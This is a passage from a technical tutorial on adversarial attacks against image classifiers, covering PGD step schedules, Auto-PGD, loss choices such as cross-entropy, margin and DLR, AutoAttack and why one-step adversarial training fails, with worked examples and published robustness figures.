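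This mistake is easy to make with standard tools. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents another attack library, defines untargeted FGSM as raising the loss against the class the model predicts for its input. This works when the model classifies the picture correctly, because the prediction is then the correct label. On an FGSM image that already fools the model, the same definition produces the error above. The tester should therefore give the second stage the correct label explicitly and confirm that the margin rises.

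A less obvious mistake is to project onto a box around the first-stage image. In the example, that box lets both pixels range from 0 to 2. The attack would move from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) and then to (2, 0), where the margin is 1.7. The first pixel has then changed by twice the budget, so the apparent improvement over 1.1 doesn't count. The box also excludes (1, −1), the best image within the real budget.

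Code that chains ready-made attacks will make this mistake if each attack treats its input as the original image. Mao and colleagues prevent it with a projection between attacks, which clips or rescales the accumulated change to fit the overall budget. For handwritten digits, Chang and colleagues deliberately left the projection out to give their second step more room. With a first step of 0.3 and a second of 0.1, a pixel could end up 0.4 from its original value. That is legitimate in their training method, but a tester could not report the result as an attack at a budget of 0.3.

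### Step length and number of steps

The number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε, because a pixel that FGSM moved the wrong way may have to cross the whole box. The two-pixel attack just meets this condition, since its four steps of 0.5 add up to the box's width of 2. Halving the step size to 0.25 would require eight steps, raising the total number of gradients from five to nine.

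*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied the same reasoning to random starts. Its 40-step attacks used a step of ε/40 from the original picture and 2ε/40 from a random point, so that every pixel could reach every allowed value. An FGSM start also needs the longer step, because if FGSM moved a pixel the wrong way, 40 steps of ε/40 would only bring it back to its original value. Kurakin's rule gives too few steps after an FGSM start, since at a budget of eight levels it gives 10 one-level steps and crossing the box takes 16.

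If the steps are very long, the attack can jump back and forth over a peak in the loss without landing near it. A common compromise between short and long steps is ε/4, which is two grey levels at a budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum, which adds part of the previous move to the current one. Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often left the lowest accuracy.

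Extra steps soon add little to the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times from random points around the same picture and found that the loss rose steadily, then levelled off after a small number of steps. Durgule saw the same within 20 steps of ε/4 on the clothing pictures. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven different step lengths. The loss again levelled off early, except with extremely short steps, which gave no better results in the end. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

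The plateau is not necessarily the maximum. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures, the final losses for each picture fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The resulting images were about as far apart as random points in the box, and some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original picture, which FGSM follows. Mądry and colleagues suggested that attacks using only gradients would not find much higher peaks than PGD does, but acknowledged that isolated ones might exist.

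Croce and Hein's results cast doubt on whether the plateau is a maximum. On well-known robust models, including ones from Mądry's group, Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss than every fixed step length they tried. Many restarts may therefore end at nearly the same loss because the search method limits them all in the same way. Their agreement is good evidence that another restart with the same settings won't help much, but weaker evidence that no point in the box has a higher loss.

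Comparing models by the height of the plateau also needs care, because losses and accuracies are comparable only at the same budget. Durgule's two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, under attacks at a budget of 0.1. This is consistent with their accuracies at that budget, 72.98% and 75.26%. At a budget of 0.2, one network kept 8.35% accuracy and the other 68.24%. Durgule sees this as a sign that the average loss is a poor guide to robustness, but the comparison would need losses measured at 0.2 as well.

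### Auto-PGD's shrinking steps

Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and may shorten them at fixed checkpoints. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and later intervals are shorter. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step length if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
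- The last checkpoint left the step length unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Each time the attack halves its step size, it continues from the best image it has stored. With a budget of eight grey levels, the step size starts at 16 and can shrink to 8, 4, 2, 1 and below. The schedule depends on the total number of iterations, so a longer run spends more time on large steps. Its loss rises more slowly at first than a shorter run's but ends higher.

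Auto-PGD also uses momentum. It computes where an ordinary projected step would land, then moves 75% of the way there, adds 25% of its previous move, and projects again. In the two-pixel example, it goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then to (1, −0.25), and reaches (1, −1) with its third gradient, while PGD with steps of 0.5 needed five gradients.

Across the 43 models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4. It beat all six PGD versions on 32 models, and the best of those versions differed from model to model. Most of the exceptions were defences with misleading gradients, where constant steps of 2ε worked best. The average gain is under one percentage point, so the main benefit is that the tester no longer has to tune the step length for each model.

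Auto-PGD can serve as the second stage, but a tester who wants to keep the first-stage image should begin with a step shorter than 2ε. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) extends the two-phase idea by switching to a different loss after the start.

### Stopping at the first error

When PGD fools a model, it usually does so within a few steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, ran PGD with steps of ε/4 on 12 robust models and counted the steps needed to fool each model on each picture. Where the attack succeeded, the median was two or three steps on every model, although a few pictures took far longer.

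An attack used only to count errors can stop as soon as the image is misclassified. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) describes a version of the basic iterative method that does this, then changes the stopping rule to require a chosen level of confidence. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) always runs every step without checking for success along the way.

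An attacker who wants a high loss needs to continue after the classifier is fooled. In the two-pixel example, PGD fools the classifier at its first step, when the correct label still has a probability of 0.45, and later steps lower that probability to 0.25. A report of a two-stage attack should therefore state the stopping rule, because two runs with the same budget and success rate can produce images with very different losses.

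### Leaving when the attack goes in circles

PGD needs the most computation on images that resist the attack, because it uses every available step on them. Doldo and colleagues found a way to reduce this computation without changing the result. PGD with a fixed step length and no momentum chooses its next image from the current one alone. If it returns to an image it has already visited, it must repeat the same sequence, so later steps can't produce any new images.

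Such cycles are common because the step length is fixed. Suppose the loss peaks between two images that are one step apart. Each step jumps over the peak, the gradient changes sign, and the next step jumps back. With thousands of pixels, some values can alternate like this while the rest stay at the edge of the box. In one cycle that Doldo and colleagues examined, successive signed gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so roughly 15% of the signs changed at each step.

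Their version of PGD stores a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and stops when one repeats. The table gives results for five of the 12 models, with a limit of 1,000 steps per picture. Each count covers the whole test set.

| Model | Dataset | PGD steps | Steps with early exit | Reduction | Robust accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 29.1 million | 2.7 million | 90.8% | 58.15% |
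| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 41.7% | 55.03% |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 million | 0.27 million | 95.4% | 59.05% |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 6.2 million | 3.4 million | 45.8% | 62.01% |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 4.5 million | 4.4 million | 1.7% | 44.93% |

As expected, accuracy was identical with and without the early exit on all 12 models. The amount of computation saved varied because PGD enters a cycle within a few dozen steps on some models but rarely does so within 1,000 steps on others. On two of the four CIFAR-100 models, the early exit saved almost no computation.

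A two-stage attack can use the same check. Once PGD repeats an image, it can't find a higher loss either, so an attack that has stored its best image can safely stop. The two-pixel attack would stop after its sixth gradient, which points out of the box at (1, −1) and returns the attack to the same corner. The published algorithm also stops at the first misclassification, and an attacker who wants a high loss has to remove that line. The savings in the table come from images on which the attack failed to fool the classifier, so they can't be used to predict how soon an attack that continues past the first misclassification will start repeating images.

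The guarantee depends on the current image fully determining each step. It fails for models that add random noise to their inputs, and for Auto-PGD, whose momentum and changing step length mean the same image can lead to different next steps.

Doldo and colleagues also report that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but this claim seems less reliable than their result on the early exit. On four of seven models, their Auto-PGD runs left accuracy between 7 and 12 percentage points higher than PGD did. For one of these, the Carmon2019 network, they report 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD. Mao and colleagues tested the same defence at the same budget and found 61.29% and 61.83%, respectively. The two PGD results nearly agree, but the Auto-PGD results differ by eight points, which suggests a fault in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD in their 2025 comparison. On the other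 three models, Auto-PGD was stronger on two and slightly weaker on the third.

### Restarts

An attacker can use the saved steps to restart from a different point. With restarts, an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly after every run. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) notes that random starting noise helps only over several restarts, because it works by sending different runs in different directions. A two-stage attack can therefore start one run from the FGSM image, but needs random or output-diversified starts for the rest.

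Doldo and colleagues tested a version that jumps to a new random point whenever it detects a cycle, with a total of 500 steps per image. On the seven CIFAR models, the jumps lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with stopping at the first cycle, and on two models accuracy was slightly higher. This is consistent with the narrow range of final losses that Mądry found. One run from the FGSM image and a few from other starting points are a sensible default. A large gain from more restarts would suggest that the first run was going badly.

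### Second stages that shrink the change

Some minimum-change attacks also have a second stage, which moves a mislabelled image closer to the original.

In the two-pixel example, such an attack could start from the FGSM image at (1, 1) and move back along the line to (0, 0). At the point (t, t) the margin is −0.3 + 1.4t − 0.8t², which reaches zero at t = 0.25. The attack would stop just before that, where the image is still misclassified by a small margin and the change is about a quarter of the budget. This is the smallest successful change anywhere in the box, measured by the largest change to either pixel. From the same first-stage image, the loss-raising attack uses the full budget and ends at (1, −1) with a margin of 1.1.

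In one mode, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's FGSM attack approaches the boundary from the other side, increasing the step length in equal increments until the label changes or the step reaches a maximum. With increments of 0.1, it would stop at (0.3, 0.3) in this example, slightly beyond the smallest change that alters the label.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built a more elaborate shrinking stage for certified models. A certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within some distance of an image. Defenders normally use certificates, but the guarantee holds just as well around a mislabelled image. Once the attack has found one, it can move towards the original by almost the full certified distance, and the label is guaranteed to stay wrong. It then gets a new certificate at the new image and moves again. The first stage also uses certificates,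 to take steps long enough to leave the region where the label cannot change. Cullen and colleagues report that their method found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change to the image by more than 10%.

They wanted to make attacks harder to detect and to test how tight the certificates are, so a small change to the image mattered more to them than a high loss. In a test with a fixed budget, shrinking the change can increase the number of errors only if the first stage exceeded the budget and the second stage brings the image back within it.

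## Choosing the loss and when to switch it

So far, the second stage has raised the cross-entropy loss against the correct label. An attacker needs this to produce confident errors, but it can cause a tester to undercount errors. For example, in the pair of CIFAR-10 pictures from Liu and colleagues, an attack that stores only the highest-loss picture would keep version A, which the classifier still labels correctly, and discard version B, which it mislabels.

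One pair shows that this can happen, but not how often. *SDM* (2026), a follow-up paper, reports the same problem for "certain natural examples", where PGD's high-loss pictures fail to fool the classifier and lower-loss pictures from other methods succeed. An attacker can choose a loss that follows the label more closely, or change the loss partway through the attack.

### Four losses and their gradients

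The table shows four losses computed from the logits of versions A and B. z_max and p_max are the highest logit and probability among the wrong classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits among all classes.

| Loss | Formula | Version A (correct) | Version B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin | z_max − z_y | −0.402 | 0.503 |
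| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (z_max − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)) | −0.358 | 0.135 |
| Probability margin | p_max − p_y | −0.100 | 0.227 |

Only cross-entropy ranks version A higher. The other three are positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

The gradient of cross-entropy shows where its effort goes:

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

Each step lowers the correct logit and raises every wrong logit in proportion to its probability. In version A, the correct logit has a weight of −0.70, and the wrong logits share +0.70. Class 6, the most probable wrong class, gets only 0.20, and the remaining 0.50 goes to eight classes that are far from becoming the top prediction.

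The margin's gradient is ∇z_max − ∇z_y, so each step tries to raise only the largest wrong-class logit. This is efficient if that logit can overtake z_y within the budget, but every other wrong class has no effect on the gradient until its logit becomes the largest among them.

Croce and Hein designed DLR to be unaffected by the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would leave its labels unchanged, but it would raise the probability of the correct class in version A from 30% to 98% and shrink the cross-entropy gradient. With a large enough factor, the computer rounds that gradient to zero. DLR stays at −0.358 whatever the factor. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) discusses MIFPE, another loss meant to limit rounding errors. In version A, the DLR gradient raises class 6 with a weight of 0.89, lowers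 the correct class with a weight of 0.57 and lowers the third-placed class with a weight of 0.32. DLR therefore favours pictures on which two classes are almost level and the rest are well behind.

The probability margin lies between cross-entropy and the logit margin. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, write its gradient as a weighted sum:

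∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_max ∇(log p_max)

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient, and the second pushes the image towards the closest competing class. In version A, class 6 receives 82% of the total upward push on the class scores, compared with 29% under cross-entropy. The gradient becomes small when the classifier is almost certain of any class, including a wrong one.

Croce and Hein also ran Auto-PGD with the margin and with DLR on their 43 models. Average robust accuracy was 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR, compared with 54.00% with cross-entropy. Some of the defences had misleading gradients, which widened the gap. On individual models, the margin did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than five points better. Cross-entropy does best on some models, so no single loss is a safe choice.

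### Why the first direction matters

A small example shows how an attack can gain from using two losses in turn. A classifier has three classes, and class 1 is correct. The attacker controls two pixel changes, a and b, each between −1 and 1. Write M₂ and M₃ for the logits of classes 2 and 3 minus the correct logit:

M₂ = −0.5 + 0.3a + 0.1b

M₃ = −0.6 − 0.4a + 0.4b

Class 2 is the closest rival on the original picture, so an attack on the margin raises both pixels to (1, 1), where M₂ is −0.1 and M₃ is −0.6. The label is still correct, but the attack can go no further because class 2 is still the closest rival and neither pixel can be raised any higher.

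Cross-entropy depends on both rivals. Its gradient with respect to a is proportional to 0.3e^(−0.5) − 0.4e^(−0.6), or about −0.04, so a full step lowers a, raises b and reaches (−1, 1). There M₃ is 0.2, and the classifier returns class 3. A margin stage that starts from this picture stays there, because class 3 now leads. If the margin stage runs first, it moves the picture to (1, 1), and cross-entropy cannot move it away.

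An attack that maximises cross-entropy can also move in the wrong direction. If the 0.3 in M₂ were 0.38, the attack would raise a as well and get stuck at (1, 1), where M₂ is −0.02. An attack targeting class 3 would still succeed.

### Switching from cross-entropy to a margin

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* tests this kind of switch on 25 robust models. Every attack starts from the original image and takes 100 steps of size ε/4 with no restarts, so all the attacks use the same amount of computation. The table shows several ways to use the 100 steps on one CIFAR-10 model, a ResNet-50 with 87.03% accuracy on unaltered images.

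| Use of the 100 steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 52.24% |
| Margin throughout | 52.59% |
| One weighted sum, 25% cross-entropy and 75% margin | 51.59% |
| 50 steps with each loss, both from the original picture | 50.75% |
| 50 margin steps, then 50 cross-entropy steps | 50.95% |
| 50 cross-entropy steps, then 50 margin steps | 50.29% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss beat using either loss alone on all 25 models. Compared with the better single loss, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Starting with cross-entropy was better than starting with the margin loss on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, and both orders beat the single losses.

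Switching losses helps only if the losses differ enough. Switching from the margin loss to DLR changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points compared with using the margin loss alone. Adding a third stage also made little difference, perhaps because each loss then had fewer steps.

When PGD uses one loss, the distance between successive images shrinks and then settles, but it jumps when the loss changes. This suggests why switching helps. A new loss gives PGD a different gradient at the same point, which could break the cycles that a fixed step length tends to cause. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only these distances and did not check whether the attack had been repeating images.

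### When one logit controls the gradient

Increasing the margin involves both raising the closest rival's logit and lowering the correct one, and these can conflict. Suppose that for one pixel the gradient of z_max is −0.2 and the gradient of −z_y is +1.0. The sum is +0.8, so the attack increases the pixel's value even though this lowers the rival's logit. That is the right choice for a very small change, but it may be wrong over the whole budget because the correct logit may soon stop falling.

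*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this using a classifier with a single input, which the attacker can change by up to 2 in either direction. The correct logit initially falls quickly as the input rises, so an attack on the full margin goes to +2, where the label is still correct. An attack on the rival's logit alone goes to −2 and fools the classifier.

Ma and colleagues measure the conflict in a real network using the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. They add up the absolute net gradients of the pixels controlled by the rival's logit, do the same for those controlled by the correct logit, and divide the larger total by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means the terms balance. A high ratio is a sign that a test may overstate robustness, but it does not predict by how much, because the ratio can fall during the attack.

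One cause is label smoothing, a training method that replaces the single correct answer with a target spread over several classes. This encourages the network to treat all wrong classes alike, which leaves the attacker with weak gradients towards any of them. Ma and colleagues trained a network with and without smoothing. PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% but the smoothed network's only to 10.86%. Their attack reduced both to 0%, so smoothing had made PGD less effective without making the network robust.

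The Margin Decomposition attack uses the first 20 of its 100 steps on one part of the margin and the other 80 on the full margin. The first stage alternates between raising z_max and lowering z_y from one restart to the next. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and decreases smoothly to zero.

On 17 defended CIFAR-10 models, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, Margin Decomposition always left lower accuracy than the best of four other untargeted attacks. The difference was between 0.5 and 2 percentage points on 11 models and larger on the other six. On a model trained with adversarial interpolation, which uses smoothed labels, accuracy was 73.05% under PGD, 50.85% under ODI and 45.07% under Margin Decomposition. Even with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, PGD left 70.70% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images.

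Ma and colleagues ran PGD and Margin Decomposition for the same total number of steps, but PGD used a constant step of ε/10, while Margin Decomposition started at 2ε. Croce and Hein had already found that longer steps alone lowered accuracy by more than nine points on feature scattering, one of the six models with large differences. Step length may therefore explain part of the 27-point gap between the two attacks on that model.

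The order of the stages had a smaller effect. On the adversarial interpolation model, Margin Decomposition, which attacks one logit at a time and then the full margin, fooled the classifier on 45.18% of test images. The first stage alone fooled it on 44.53%, and reversing the stages lowered the rate to 43.17%.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* suggests that the benefit of Margin Decomposition may come just from changing losses. With 100 steps and the same step schedule, its three-loss attack did better than Margin Decomposition on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 models, by an average of 0.15 points on those 13. But the 15 models do not include the four on which Ma and colleagues found the worst imbalance. The result supports simple switching on ordinary robust models, but does not show whether it would work as well where one logit controls the gradient.

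### Stages built on probabilities

*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* introduced an attack called GAMA, which changes its loss gradually. The 2020 paper defines the loss as:

p_max − p_y + λ‖p(x') − p(x)‖²

The last term is the squared distance between the class probabilities of the altered and original pictures. It rewards any change in the output, much as the second step of Chang and colleagues' two-step training method does. Its weight λ falls steadily to zero, leaving only the probability margin. The term's gradient is zero at the original picture, but GAMA starts away from it by moving every pixel up or down at random by the full budget.

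In single runs of 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 defences, GAMA lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points more than the best of the other attacks. FAB, usually the second strongest, took about six times as long as GAMA for the same number of steps. With GAMA's step schedule, the three-loss alternating attack matched or beat GAMA on 13 of 15 models. Most of the differences were below 0.2 points, so a tester has little reason to prefer either attack.

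The Probability Margin Attack (PMA), from Xie and colleagues, applies Margin Decomposition's two-stage schedule to probabilities. It spends 25 steps either raising p_max or lowering p_y, then 75 steps raising p_max − p_y. The main tests use a single run, whose first 25 steps lower p_y in the published algorithm.

Lowering p_y with signed steps is the same as raising cross-entropy, because the gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the positive number p_y, so their signs are identical apart from rounding. A single PMA run therefore consists of 25 cross-entropy steps followed by 75 probability-margin steps, and closely resembles loss alternation.

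Xie and colleagues tested 29 leading robust models, including a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% accuracy on unaltered images. After 100 PGD steps, this network's robust accuracy was 70.31% with cross-entropy, 68.31% with DLR, 68.22% with the margin and 68.10% with the probability margin. Attacks that switched losses lowered it further, to 67.46% with loss alternation and 67.33% with PMA. On this network, replacing cross-entropy with any of the other losses therefore lowered robust accuracy by about two points, and those losses differed from each other by at most 0.21 points. Switching lowered it by 0.6 to 0.8 points more than the best single loss. The probability margin had a larger advantage on ImageNet, where it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.22 points more than the best of the other three losses.

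PMA's lead over Margin Decomposition is less informative because Xie and colleagues gave each attack one run, so Margin Decomposition could attack only one of its two logits. They also found that splitting PMA's 100 steps into five restarts weakened the attack, raising accuracy on the same network from 67.33% to 67.65%.

Liu and colleagues' attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), has five stages. The first lowers p_y, which again amounts to raising cross-entropy. Stages two to five raise p_max relative to p_y while lowering the second-, third-, fourth- and fifth-largest probabilities in turn. Each stage starts from the previous stage's image, and the cycle can repeat.

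The later stages use a ratio that Liu and colleagues call DPDR. While the image is still classified correctly, the ratio for stage n is (p_max − p_y) / (p_max − p_(n)), where p_(n) is the nth-largest probability and a tiny constant added to the denominator keeps it above zero. In stage two, p_(2) equals p_max, so the denominator is just the constant and the step is the same as for the probability margin. In stage three, the ratio resembles DLR, with probabilities in place of logits. Stages three to five reduce the probabilities of classes that are unlikely to become the predicted label, which is what version A needs.

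In the main comparison, SDM, PGD, the margin attack and both untargeted forms of Auto-PGD each ran for 1,000 steps. SDM's steps were split into five cycles of five 40-step stages. Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and two types of budget, SDM's average error rate was 2.80 percentage points higher than that of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 1.57 points higher than that of Auto-PGD with DLR. On TRADES, one of the CIFAR-10 defences, the error rate was 53.30% for SDM, 49.61% for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 52.86% for Auto-PGD with DLR.

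AutoAttack ran with its default settings, so it and SDM did not use the same amount of computation. Liu and colleagues also did not compare SDM with loss alternation, GAMA, Margin Decomposition or PMA. Their experiment shows that SDM beats attacks with a single loss, but it does not show that five stages are better than two.

### One cross-entropy gradient, then DLR

Al-Najjar and Jelasity improved the attack with an even smaller change. Auto-PGD computes a gradient at its starting image before it enters its main loop. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for this initialisation and untargeted DLR for every later step, so only one gradient comes from cross-entropy if the model has no random components.

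This gradient has a large effect because Auto-PGD's long first step works like a full FGSM step. Variant A is therefore very close to FGSM followed by an iterative attack. It differs from the recipe in that its iterations raise DLR, which may leave the true-label loss lower than cross-entropy iterations would.

Variant B reverses the order, using DLR for the initialisation and cross-entropy for the main loop. Variant A+ adds a few steps to Variant A before the ordinary DLR steps. These extra steps use a reversed targeted loss to push each image away from its tenth most probable class, which on CIFAR-10 is the least probable one. Lowering that class relative to the correct one does not directly fool the classifier, so these steps serve as exploration. The attack measures the share of images that keep the same tenth-ranked class from one step to the next, and switches to ordinary DLR when that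 share first jumps sharply.

The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for six WideResNets. Each untargeted attack had one run of 100 steps. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR (A) | A+ | DLR, then cross-entropy (B) | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 69.55% | 67.29% |
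| CIFAR-10, 70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 72.88% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100, 28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 43.01% | 38.81% |
| CIFAR-100, 70-16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 43.14% | 42.88% | 47.19% | 42.70% |
| SVHN, 28-10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 67.51% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet, 28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 36.45% | 31.28% |

The CIFAR-10 28-10 network appears to be the one Xie and colleagues tested, because the architecture, training source and clean accuracy are the same. The two groups' cross-entropy and DLR results agree to within 0.1 points, which is good evidence that both ran these attacks correctly.

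On this network, changing the first loss from DLR to cross-entropy made the attack succeed on 56 more of the 10,000 test images (0.56%). The reverse change also helped, since Variant B did better than using cross-entropy throughout. But Variant B used the weaker loss for nearly all its steps and finished well behind Variant A. The loss used in the main loop matters most, and starting with a different loss adds a smaller benefit.

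The study covers 12 models. The attacks used a different type of budget on three of them, and five restarts on the four from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. On every model, Variant A beat DLR and A+ beat Variant A. Al-Najjar and Jelasity report one result for each setting without repeating it for different random seeds, so a gap of a few hundredths of a point means little. But the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it holds across all 12 models.

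The untargeted attacks all took about the same time. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, Variant A took 276 seconds and the targeted attack took 1,938, about seven times as long. The time saved depends on the number of restarts. On the RobustBench models, where the untargeted attacks had five restarts, the targeted attack took less than twice as long.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity recommend replacing the DLR attack in AutoAttack with Variant A or A+. Their results suggest that this would probably help little if AutoAttack keeps the targeted attack. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, combining the targeted attack with each of the five untargeted ones left accuracy between 67.25% and 67.31%. Variant A is more useful as a quick test that runs without the targeted attack.

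### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack covers the weaknesses of individual losses by running four attacks and keeping every success:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original picture.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest successful change, using the same number of targets and steps per target.
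- Square Attack tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and uses only the model's output, without any gradients.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The targeted DLR loss for a target class t is:

(z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator differs from that of ordinary DLR because the ordinary one would make the ratio exactly −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, leaving the attack with no gradient to follow.

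Attacking target classes separately handles the case in the three-class example where both untargeted losses follow the wrong rival. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted DLR runs with five untargeted ones, so the targeted attack had 900 steps and the untargeted one 500. The targeted attack reduced accuracy further on 35 of the 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models. The difference was 1.10 points on one well-known robust model and 11.86 on the adversarial interpolation model. The extra steps may explain part of the small differences, but they are unlikely to explain one of almost 12 points.

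AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 deterministic models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Its four component attacks failed on different models. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The cross-entropy attack is still worth including because it was the strongest of the four against defences that add randomness.

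Attacks that switch losses improve little on the full AutoAttack set. When Ma and colleagues put two forms of Margin Decomposition into a similar set of four attacks, accuracy on 17 models was at most 0.40 points lower than under AutoAttack. Margin Decomposition by itself exposed most of the 37-point overestimate on the adversarial interpolation model but missed about nine points, leaving accuracy at 45.07% compared with 36.46% under AutoAttack.

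Researchers still use AutoAttack as a standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Some researchers shorten it to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, reduces the number of steps from 100 to 40 and attacks a quarter of the CIFAR test images. This is reasonable for comparing models tested in the same way, but the scores can't be compared directly with those from the full AutoAttack. With 2,500 images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is also about one percentage point when accuracy is near 50%, which is larger than most gains from switching losses.

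### What a tester should choose

To get a result comparable with published scores, the tester should run the full AutoAttack with its standard settings. Cross-entropy alone is a poor substitute because it overstated robustness by about three points on the 92.44% CIFAR-10 network and by 35 points on the adversarial interpolation model.

For frequent checks while developing a model, a single 100-step run that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR or a margin loss is a better use of time than AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model, PMA took 718 seconds for 10,000 photographs, while AutoAttack took 22,328. If the model seems robust to the quick attack, targeted Auto-PGD is the best attack to add. Together, PMA and targeted Auto-PGD lowered accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack on all 29 of Xie and colleagues' models, in about a quarter of the time. The targeted runs are essential when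 the defence uses label smoothing or another method that makes the wrong classes look alike.

An attacker who wants confident errors should return to cross-entropy once the image is misclassified. DLR does not measure confidence. Doubling every logit in version B would raise the true-label loss from 1.057 to 1.319 but leave DLR at 0.135. The probability margin does measure confidence, but its gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes certain. None of the attacks above returns to cross-entropy at the first error, so the tester should confirm that the loss rises. When choosing which image to store, the attack should also prefer any misclassified image to a correctly classified one, and use the true-label loss only to choose between misclassified images.

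## Why training against one-step attacks fails

During adversarial training, the model changes in response to the attack, which does not happen in a robustness test. If the attack has a systematic weakness, training can produce weights that make the attack fail while the model still mislabels other images in the same box. This happens often with one-step attacks and much less with PGD.

### A minimisation around a maximisation

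The training objective is min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)], and the training code approximates it batch by batch:

1. Attack each picture with the current weights θ, to find a perturbation δ within the budget that gives a high loss.
2. Hold the attacked pictures fixed and adjust θ slightly to lower their loss, measured against the correct labels.
3. Repeat with the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues point out that a low value of this objective would guarantee robustness to attacks within the budget. If the highest loss in a picture's box is low, no such attack can fool the model on that picture. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and the first step of the loop only estimates it.

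A better estimate takes more computation. Seven-step PGD needs eight gradient computations per training step, seven for the attack and one for the weights. FGSM needs only two, so FGSM training should take about a quarter of the time.

A one-pixel example shows what can go wrong. Let a be the change to the pixel, between −1 and 1, and let the margin be M(a) = −0.5 + 3a − 3a².

| Change a | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
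|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.50 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.50 |

The gradient at the original picture is 3, so FGSM raises the pixel to a = 1, where the margin is as large as it was at the start. The classifier mislabels every picture with a between 0.21 and 0.79, but FGSM training never includes these pictures, so the training loss doesn't penalise the errors. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the worst picture, at a = 0.5, in two steps. The second stage of a two-stage attack also reaches it in two steps, starting from the FGSM picture at a = 1.

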